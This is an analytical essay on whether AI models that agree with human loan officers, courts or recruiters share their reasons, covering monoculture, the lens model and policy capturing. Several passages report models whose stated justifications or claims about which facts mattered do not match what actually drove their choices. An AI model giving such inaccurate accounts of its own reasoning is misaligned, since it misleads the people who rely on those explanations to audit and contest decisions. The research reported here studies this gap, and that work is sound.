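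Comparing several models can reveal some human disagreement. In the text-classification tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people than on texts that did not. A bank could therefore use disagreement among several models as a warning that a file is controversial.

But it would be a poor estimate of how officers would split. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with those of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The total variation distance between the two sets of votes was 0.19 on the items where people agreed most and 0.35 where they agreed least. Some of this increase is due to chance, since nine randomly chosen people would also match the hundred less closely on a divisive item.

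### Is human variation error or disagreement?

Removing human variation is easiest to justify when a task has a best answer. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave three language models two tasks from experimental economics. In one, a seller sets the lowest price they will accept in each of 60 auctions. The models earned about as much as people, or slightly more, but their prices varied less, with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for people. In the other task, a vendor decides how many newspapers to order before knowing demand. People's orders varied widely, while the models' stayed close to the most profitable number.

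Feng and colleagues also showed the models the first 30 rounds of a real person's auction prices and asked them to continue in the same way. This halved the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the models' prices and that person's later prices, from 0.62 to 0.31. They warn that giving models human data may also give them human biases.

Human variability can be both an error and a central feature of choice under uncertainty, though Nanyang Technological University's summary of this research, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, calls it "not an error but a central feature". A vendor who orders the wrong number of newspapers loses money and has no reason to want a model that does the same, but a researcher who uses models to simulate vendors needs the models to make those mistakes, or the simulation will be inaccurate.

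Researchers who collect human labels have had a similar dispute for decades. A classic 1979 method, described in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), assumes that each item has one correct label and that annotators who choose another are mistaken. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement can instead show that people interpret the same item differently. Their view has grown into a movement called perspectivism, according to *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that aims to remove careless answers while keeping real disagreement. It warns that methods which treat the consensus as correct can discard the valid views of minorities.

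Distributional agreement doesn't show whether a split in decisions comes from error or disagreement. Suppose that at one bank, 60% of officers would always approve the van and 40% would always refuse it, because they disagree about whether illness excuses missed payments. At another bank, every officer is inconsistent and approves the van with probability 0.6, depending on mood or the previous file. Both banks have a 60–40 split, so a model that approves 60% of the time matches both perfectly.

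Giving officers the same file again after they have forgotten it would distinguish the two banks. Every officer at the first bank would repeat their decision, while officers at the second would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Real cases are probably a mixture of the two. *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes people's preferences in its controversial cases as both "contested and unstable", so some of the variation in those cases may come from individuals changing their own answers.

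Nobody would defend the second bank's inconsistency, and a model that removed it would be an improvement. The first bank is a harder case because its officers have principled reasons for their decisions, yet an applicant's result still depends on which officer picks up the file. A model that approved 60% of identical applicants at random would still leave the result to chance, and it would have no principle behind any of its decisions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* likewise does not recommend that assistants draw their advice at random from the range of human opinion, and it leaves open what they should do instead.

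The model could better preserve legitimate disagreement by reporting it. It could give the same answer to every applicant like the one with the van and add that it expects 40% of officers to disagree. The bank could then send such files to a person or decide on a policy about illness. *Judging with Confidence* trains models to predict how people's preferences are distributed, which is the kind of estimate this would require. The bank would still have to check the estimate against real officers, because the spread of the models' own answers is a bad guide to how much officers disagree.

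### When many institutions use similar models

Variation between officers also gives applicants a second chance. Suppose that 100 people each apply to five banks. Any officer would approve half of them with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4, independently of the other officers. The number refused by all five banks is then, on average,

50 × 0.4⁵ + 50 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 4.4

If all five banks use a model that always gives the officers' more common answer, each bank still approves half the applicants, and majority agreement is perfect. But all five now refuse the same 50 people. This is often called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

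Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

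The researchers then simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the models, because human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. The simulation didn't include human recruiters, so it doesn't measure how often they would agree.

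Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied where the similarity comes from. They compared the base version of each of ten fairly small open models, trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant. The models chose which of two invented candidates to call for an interview. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%.

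Most of the increase came from agreement that had nothing to do with race, gender or age. Bone and colleagues attribute it to the models getting better at recognising merit, such as relevant skills. That is plausible, but their measures of merit explained only 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, so the models may also share preferences that have little to do with the job. Each candidate also faced the same rival under all ten models, whereas someone who applies to ten real firms faces different competitors.

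Shared bias made exclusion unequal across groups. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. Across combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. A firm that tested only its own model might find a small age penalty but could not see that other firms' models penalised the same people.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed the same applicants across several employers that used algorithms from one company, pymetrics, and found that many were not recommended for any position they applied for. In a simulation where all applicants applied to every position, each received at least one recommendation. When they applied to more positions than they had in reality, but not to all of them, some were still rejected everywhere.

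*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture leaves more people without jobs. If two firms rank candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the next. A candidate rejected by one firm may therefore be hired by another, and the number of people hired depends on the number of jobs. Monoculture may still change who is left out, which is a serious problem if those people mostly belong to one race or gender.

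Another simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. When 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, those hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the most popular applicants could choose among several offers. Making 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

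The argument is much weaker for loans. A firm with a vacancy has to hire someone, so a candidate moves up the list as others take jobs elsewhere. A bank usually doesn't have to make a fixed number of loans, and it can refuse everyone its model scores below a cut-off. Other people getting loans would not raise the score of the applicant with the van. If every bank used the same model and the same cut-off, they would all refuse her, even though six out of ten officers would have approved her.

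## Why the same decisions do not show the same reasons

A model can agree with a bank's officers on hundreds of files and still be deciding by postcode, because very different rules can produce the same decisions.

### Many rules fit the same record

Suppose each file at a bank contains ten yes-or-no facts, so that there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible files. If the officers have decided 600 of these, a rule that matches all their decisions can still approve or refuse each of the other 424. That leaves 2⁴²⁴ rules that match every decision so far. For any file the officers haven't decided, half of those rules approve it and half refuse it. Perfect agreement on past files therefore can't show, by itself, which rule a model uses or what it will do with a new file.

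Nearly all of these rules are absurd, but two simple rules can also fit almost the same record. Suppose one lender refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income, and another refuses anyone who lives in a district called Northside. In one year, 1,000 people apply to both lenders. Another 1,000 apply the next year, after a new factory in Northside has let many people there pay off their debts.

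| | Applicants | Debt lender refuses | Postcode lender refuses | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, first year | 200 | 190 | 200 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, first year | 800 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Northside, second year | 200 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Elsewhere, second year | 800 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first year the lenders agree on 98% of files, and kappa is 0.94. In the second year they disagree on 160 files instead of 20, and agreement falls to 84%. In Northside it falls from 95% to 25%. Neither lender has changed its rule. All 140 extra disagreements concern applicants in Northside with low debts, whom only the postcode lender refuses.

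A careful bank could have found the difference in the first year by reading the 20 files on which the lenders disagreed. But it might easily have dismissed them as noise, since loan officers often disagree on more than 2% of files. If the applicants with high debts had been exactly those who lived in Northside, the lenders would have agreed on every file.

In that case, collecting more files from the same year would not have helped. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose a method takes the record and outputs "debt" with probability q and "postcode" otherwise. The method is right with probability q if the record came from the debt lender, and with probability 1 − q if it came from the postcode lender. One of these probabilities is at most one half, so for at least one lender the method does no better than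 a coin flip, however long the record is.

Different rules can also fit real data about equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models of nearly equal accuracy on eight datasets and found that between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions. Models can differ even when their decisions are identical. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) constructs two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, although one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. If a bank that refused applicants above 50% lowered its limit to 30%, it would refuse that person only if it used the second model.

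Agreement is still some evidence of shared reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared language models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 fair-trial cases. The more closely a model's weighting of the facts resembled the court's, the more of the court's rulings it matched, with a correlation of 0.85. Weller and Barkett found no reliable link of this kind on German credit files. There, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini matched the bank's ratings about equally often (52.5% and 48.3%), but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, so they must have disagreed with each other on at least 62.5% of the files.

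### What people want and how they err

Some developers hope to infer people's preferences from their decisions, so that a machine can pursue what people want better than they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It is difficult even if people never make mistakes, because many different sets of preferences can account for the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

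Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that reasons are even harder to infer from decisions when people make mistakes. For example, a loan officer might refuse creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood. The refusals would be the same whether the officer wanted to make good loans but misjudged the neighbourhood, or judged it correctly but wanted to exclude its residents.

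In their formal version, a policy π states what a person does in every possible situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skills and biases. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. For any policy, at least these explanations fit:

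- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. R is 0 everywhere, and p gives π whatever R is.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. R is 1 for the action they take and 0 for every other action.
- The person always picks the action they want least. R is −1 for the action they take and 0 for every other action.
- The person wants the opposite of what they really want, and their planning is reversed too. If (p, R) is the true explanation, this one is (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative.

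Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying p to R gives the policy π, so every explanation contains the policy and can't be much shorter than it. Habit, perfect rationality and perfect perversity each need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

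Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The result assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help. Banks know far less than this about their officers, so this assumption makes the result stronger. The result also assumes that the observer has no other kind of evidence and rules out no planner in advance, however strange. It assumes a reasonable programming language too, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Showing the officer records of good repayment would not settle the matter either, because an officer who kept refusing might be prejudiced or might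 be bad at learning from statistics.

One way to choose between explanations that fit the same decisions is to make assumptions about how people's choices relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. A common one is that people usually choose what they prefer and make mistakes at random, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. Inferring preferences can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps estimated drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

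Another way to tell reasons apart is to look at how the decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to decide, as long as the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

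People judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Two loan officers who agree on 98% of files have also had similar training and similar lives, which is a further reason to think they decide in the same way. The bank has less of this background to rely on with a model.

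### Three meanings of "the same reasons"

A *cue* is a fact about a case that may influence the decision, such as income or missed payments. In one sense, the model and the officers have the same reasons if they give each cue the same weight. The weights that someone's choices imply are their *decision policy*. Estimating it takes many decisions on files in which the cues vary separately, but in the first-year files from the two lenders, debt and postcode vary separately in only 20 cases.

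"The same reasons" can also mean that the same changes to a file would change both the model's decision and the officers'. A decision's *operative reasons* are the facts that would change it if they were different. Finding them requires an experiment in which the model and the officers judge pairs of files that differ in one fact.

Two officers can give missed payments the same average weight and still respond differently to the same applicant. Suppose the first takes 10 points off every applicant who has missed payments. The second takes off 20, but nothing if a note mentions illness, as it does for half of these applicants. Both take off 10 points on average. The woman who wants a van has such a note, so removing the missed payments from her file would raise her score by 10 points with the first officer and leave it unchanged with the second.

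Finally, the model and the officers might justify their decisions in the same way. Comparing these justifications, or *stated reasons*, requires explanations from both sides. It also requires checking that each explanation fits the decisions, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much simpler moral thinking.

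Two deciders can respond to debt in the same way but justify their responses differently. A loan officer might refuse applicants with high debts to protect the bank from losses, while a model might refuse them to protect the applicants from hardship. If the government began to guarantee these loans, the officer would no longer have a reason to refuse, but the model still would. Different justifications can therefore indicate that two deciders would respond differently to a fact that nobody has yet varied.

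In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which fifty people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. Even when the ratings were similar, people referred to outside facts and experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns in language. Quattrociocchi concludes that models match people for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The experiment is evidence that the stated reasons differed, but showing that the ratings were actually made for different reasons would require altering the news sources and comparing how the ratings changed.

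### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, similarly distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it.

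Competence in this sense depends on the reasons that actually produce a model's decisions, but the standard for those reasons is whether they are morally relevant, not whether a person shares them. A model that copied an officer's prejudice against a neighbourhood would share the officer's reasons and still lack moral competence. Haas and colleagues propose testing models on new questions in which some changes matter morally and others do not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

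Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model had to choose between stopping a chemical leak and waiting for permission. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts and at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. Changing only the wording shifted how often one model took a given action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

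Libert and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. Four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the chemical leak, and most models either held steady or moved consistently in one direction when the severity rose. No people took the test, so it can't show that models are less stable than loan officers. Stability also wouldn't prove that a model's reasons are good, since the postcode lender always gives the same answer to a reworded file.

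Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' verdicts, which weakens claims of agreement that rest on a single prompt. They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models match human moral judgements do not hold up.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that researchers have become too pessimistic about models' moral reasoning. They used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68 to 72% of these points, weighted by importance, when they discussed the dilemmas freely, but 84 to 89% when they had to write such a list themselves. This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small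 model, also covered 81% when it wrote a list, so the task may be too easy to distinguish strong moral reasoning from weak. The results also don't show that the listed considerations affect what a model decides.

### Why reasons might matter

The most practical argument for caring about a model's reasons is that conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has the exact success rates of two treatments. It chooses the new treatment, which works in 60% of patients, over the old one, which works in 40%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs about cause and effect that both fit everything the AI has done so far. Under the first, the new treatment would now work in 80% of patients and the old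 one in 20%. Under the second, the new treatment would work in 40% and the old one in 80%, so the AI would switch to the old treatment.

Past behaviour can still rule out some decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. A bank that had lent to many people with low debts in Northside would know much more about what the postcode lender would do after the factory opened.

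Economists have the same reason to study preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had changed so little that economists could not tell from past sales what a large cut would do. They estimated what car buyers wanted and used this to predict their choices under other taxes. Such a prediction depends on the assumptions behind the estimate, but economists could not have made one without some view of buyers' reasons.

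Reasons also matter to people who want to contest a decision. Colorado's new statute will let many of them ask for a human to reconsider, but they need to know what to dispute. Suppose the postcode lender told everyone it refused that their debts were too high. In the first year this would have been true of 190 of the 200, so the explanation would have looked accurate. But the lender would still refuse an applicant who paid off her debts and applied again from the same postcode.

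People may also care how an institution decides, not only what it decides. Weller and Barkett connect this with research on procedural justice, such as Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Someone refused a loan because of high debts may accept the decision, but may reasonably object to the same refusal if the lender looked only at their postcode. However, this is an argument for deciding for good reasons, so it supports copying the officers' reasons only when they are good.

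### If the decisions matched in every possible case

Suppose a model gave the same decision as the officers on every possible file, including files that nobody will ever write. An applicant would get the same answer from both, whatever happened to debts in Northside. Any difference in their reasons would then seem to have no practical effect.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, describes a parallel case in physics, a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from relativity, and anyone who only wanted predictions could use either.

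One reply is that nobody can observe a match in every possible case. Even ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 different files, and real files also contain free text, which can vary without limit. So anyone who claims that a model would always match the officers must rely on a view about how the model decides, as well as on its past decisions.

The objection's "every possible case" includes every file with one fact changed, so a model that matched the officers on all of them would have the same operative reasons. The debt lender and the postcode lender could never match in this way. Anyone who raises the objection therefore already requires the same operative reasons, and dismisses only any remaining difference in motives or justifications.

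Motives still matter if someone plans to act on them, and the post says the parallel with physics fails at this point. A comment on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning, who may enjoy it or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An AI that only predicts the person's behaviour can ignore the difference, but one meant to help has to know whether to make more coffee or less.

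A bank that only wants to reproduce its officers' decisions can likewise ignore their motives. But if it wants a model that does what the officers are trying to do, without their mistakes, it has to decide which refusals are mistakes. If the officers turn down creditworthy people because they overestimate the risk, the improved model should approve more of them. If they instead want to deny those people loans, a model that served their wishes better would refuse even more of them.

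## Comparing the weight given to each fact

A bank can use several hundred of a loan officer's decisions to estimate roughly how much weight the officer gives each fact, though a single decision reveals little about the officer's reasons. The bank can make the same estimate for a model and compare the two.

### Turning decisions into weights

Psychologists call this method *policy capturing*. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes it as using repeated judgements of objects with varying cues to estimate the weight of each cue.

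Someone first has to code each loan file into cues, such as the applicant's income, the number of missed payments and whether the applicant lives in a certain district. Suppose the officers and the model then each score every file from 0 to 100. The bank fits the same formula to both sets of scores:

score ≈ a + b₁ × income + b₂ × missed payments + b₃ × district

Regression finds the constant a and the weights b that bring the formula's scores as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers usually rescale the cues first so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the weight on income would depend on whether the bank recorded it in dollars or in thousands of dollars. For yes-or-no decisions, they often use logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum of the cues but predicts the probability of a yes.

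The weights are the decision policy. Suppose they come out like this:

| | Income | Missed payments | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | +4 | −3 | 0 |
| Model | +4 | 0 | −3 |

The officers and the model reward income equally, but the model penalises the district where the officers penalise missed payments. *Cosine similarity* puts a number on this. Multiply the two weights for each cue, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of its squares (here 5 for both):

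cosine similarity = (4 × 4 + (−3) × 0 + 0 × (−3)) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. It would not change if the model took 20 points off every applicant's score, because that alters only the constant a, so the bank still needs the signed disagreement to find out whether the model is harsher.

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, proposed using such formulas to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Most of the theory comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates it with a tourist in Manhattan who can't observe the heights of skyscrapers directly and has to guess them from imperfect cues,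 such as the number of floors. Brunswik compared such cues to a lens between a person and a hidden fact. His *lens model* describes how well each cue indicates the truth and how much it influences the person's judgement.

Kenneth Hammond began using the lens model to study professional judgement in the 1950s. He and two colleagues published an equation for a judge's accuracy in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker gave it its usual form the same year. In 1965 Hammond replaced the hidden fact with a second person to study why two people disagree. This substitution, which also removes the need for an outcome, is possible because the lens model has two symmetrical sides (Brunswik Society, 2025).

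### The lens model equation

If the bank fits the formula to the officers' scores and to the model's scores on the same files, then

r = G × Rh × Rm + C × √(1 − Rh²) × √(1 − Rm²)

- r is the correlation between the officers' scores and the model's scores. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Rh is the correlation between the officers' real scores and the scores that their formula predicts. It is low if the officers are inconsistent or respond to something the formula leaves out.
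- Rm is the same for the model.
- G is the correlation between the scores that the two formulas predict, so it measures how similar the two policies are in effect.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning whatever remains of each real score after subtracting the formula's prediction.

The equation follows from splitting every score into a prediction and a leftover. The leftovers from a regression have no linear relationship with the cues, so the officers' leftovers are uncorrelated with the predictions of the model's scores, and the model's leftovers are uncorrelated with the predictions of the officers' scores. Any correlation between the two sets of scores must therefore come from the predictions or from the leftovers. The equation contains R and √(1 − R²) because these are the standard deviations of the predictions and the leftovers when the scores have a standard deviation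 of 1. All of this holds exactly for ordinary regression but not for logistic regression.

Suppose that Rh is 0.7 and Rm is 0.95. A gap in this direction is plausible, since people apply their weights inconsistently and language models are often more consistent, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Two models could then reach almost the same correlation with the officers in different ways:

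| | G | C | Part of r from predictions | Part of r from leftovers | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.532 | 0.022 | 0.554 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.399 | 0.156 | 0.555 |

Model A weighs the coded cues much as the officers do. Model B weighs them less like the officers but shares something else with them, perhaps a similar reading of uncoded notes about illness. A bank that looked only at r, which is about 0.55 for both, could not tell the models apart. If the notes disappeared from the files and the leftovers became unrelated, with nothing else changing, Model A's correlation with the officers would fall to 0.53 and Model B's to 0.40.

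A C of 0.7 would be unusually high. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of about 0.08 from earlier research. But those studies compared people's judgements with outcomes. C might be higher between officers and a language model when both read the same free text.

The equation also shows how much inconsistency can lower agreement. If the model's policy were identical to the officers' (G = 1) and the leftovers were unrelated, r would be only 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. The model would appear to disagree with the officers when the officers were departing from their own usual weights. For this reason, James Naylor and colleagues suggested in the 1960s that researchers compare raters by G instead of r, as Goldberg (1970) reports in *Man Versus Model of Man*. G is the better measure of whether two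 deciders have similar policies, but it is less useful to an applicant, who is affected by the actual decision.

### Why a formula can beat the person it imitates

If the officers' inconsistency is mostly random error, removing it should make their decisions more accurate. Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each saw the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

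86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The figure was still 79% when Goldberg fitted the formulas on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest. But the gain was small. A typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for a typical formula's.

The lens model equation shows where the gain comes from. Put the diagnosis in the place of the model, and let Re be how well the cues predict the diagnosis and Rs how well they predict the psychologist's ratings. Then

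psychologist's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

formula's accuracy = G × Re

In Goldberg's data, G averaged 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs averaged 0.77 and C averaged 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist loses about 0.07 of this through inconsistency and regains about 0.05 through insights the formula doesn't capture. A formula beats the person when the loss is bigger than the gain.

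That is the usual result. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that the formulas were more accurate than the people in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, so a bank with experienced officers can expect only a small gain.

One experiment on loan officers shows how easily such a small difference can reverse. Dawes describes how 43 officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and the formulas fitted to their judgements about 72%, so the researcher concluded that the formulas had failed. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and fitted new formulas to the same judgements, and 72% of these were more accurate than the officers they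 were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right about 80% of the firms, more than the officers or the formulas.

Dawes also gives a reason to doubt that these formulas work by extracting an expert's wisdom. Dawes and a colleague built formulas with random weights but kept the direction of each cue, so a better test score always counted in a student's favour. For Goldberg's patients, the random weights did about as well as the psychologists' own (0.30 against 0.31), and equal weights did better (0.34). When graduate students predicted other students' grades, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas fitted to those predictions reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Most of the improvement seems to come from applying any sensible formula consistently.

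For a bank, these results mean a model's disagreement with an officer can be a good sign. A model that follows the officer's usual weights will disagree on files the officer read when tired or distracted, and it will probably be right more often on those. The bank can build such a model without knowing who repaid. But as Goldberg notes, quoting an earlier book, the model also copies any misconception the judges share.

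Averaging several people's judgements is another way to remove random error. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was higher than the typical formula's and slightly higher than that of a formula fitted to the average.

### A court and a bank

Weller and Barkett used policy capturing in their study of the European Court of Human Rights and German credit files. The court had found a violation in half of the 1,000 fair-trial cases. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case into 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided each case from a structured profile. Weller and Barkett fitted the same logistic regression to the court's rulings and to each model's decisions, using a ridge penalty on large weights so that a few odd cases couldn't distort the result.

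The models' cosine similarity with the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 also scored above 0.8, while DeepSeek-v3.2, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted the scores, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will weigh facts more like a court does.

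The correlation of 0.85 between a model's similarity to the court and its share of matching rulings confirms that the fitted weights capture something real about the decisions, but it adds little independent evidence about reasons. The 30 data points come from only ten models, each tested with three prompts, so they are not fully independent. The lens model equation also makes a strong correlation likely, because agreement with the court depends mainly on G if the leftovers contribute little and the models are about equally consistent.

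The cues also covered only part of what influenced the court. When the formula fitted to the court's own rulings compared a case with a violation to one without, it scored the violation higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similarity of 0.84 therefore describes only how closely a model's use of these 45 cues matches the court's.

Weller and Barkett then told each model whether the court had treated each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Models that were already close to the court changed little. In another version, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved about as much as before, but Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity fell by 0.35.

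The results for German credit files were much worse. The comparison used 600 files, half rated good and half bad, with 20 cues.

| | Share approved | Matches with the bank's ratings | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | +0.03 |

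Weller and Barkett emphasise that very different policies produced nearly the same accuracy. The reason is that when half the files are good and half are bad, anyone who approves at random matches the ratings 50% of the time on average, whatever share they approve. The models' similar scores mainly show that none of them decided as the bank did. A formula fitted to the bank's own ratings matched 71.5% of them.

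Each model did follow a clear policy, though it differed from the bank's. Formulas separated the files a model approved from those it refused much more reliably than they separated the bank's good ratings from its bad ones. They scored 91 to 94% for the models and 78% for the bank, on the same scale where 50% is guessing.

It is also unclear whether the ratings record the bank's decisions. Many researchers who use this dataset take "good" and "bad" to mean whether the borrower later kept to the loan contract. If they are right, the "bank's policy" in this study is a pattern of defaults, and the study measured outcome accuracy instead of agreement with loan officers.

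### Passing the bank's weights to a model

Weller and Barkett also told the models how much weight the bank had given each fact. The models then relied more on ordinary financial facts. The average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, the weight on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18, and the weight on the loan amount from 0.08 to 0.16.

Facts protected by discrimination law did not follow this pattern. The bank gave a relative weight of 0.16 to a cue that combined sex with marital status and 0.13 to being a foreign worker, about as much as it gave to housing or time in a job. The models started at 0.08 and 0.11. After they received the bank's weights, their reliance on sex and marital status hardly changed. Four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status and the other relied on it as much as before, although the models' own statements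 about which facts mattered did not match these results.

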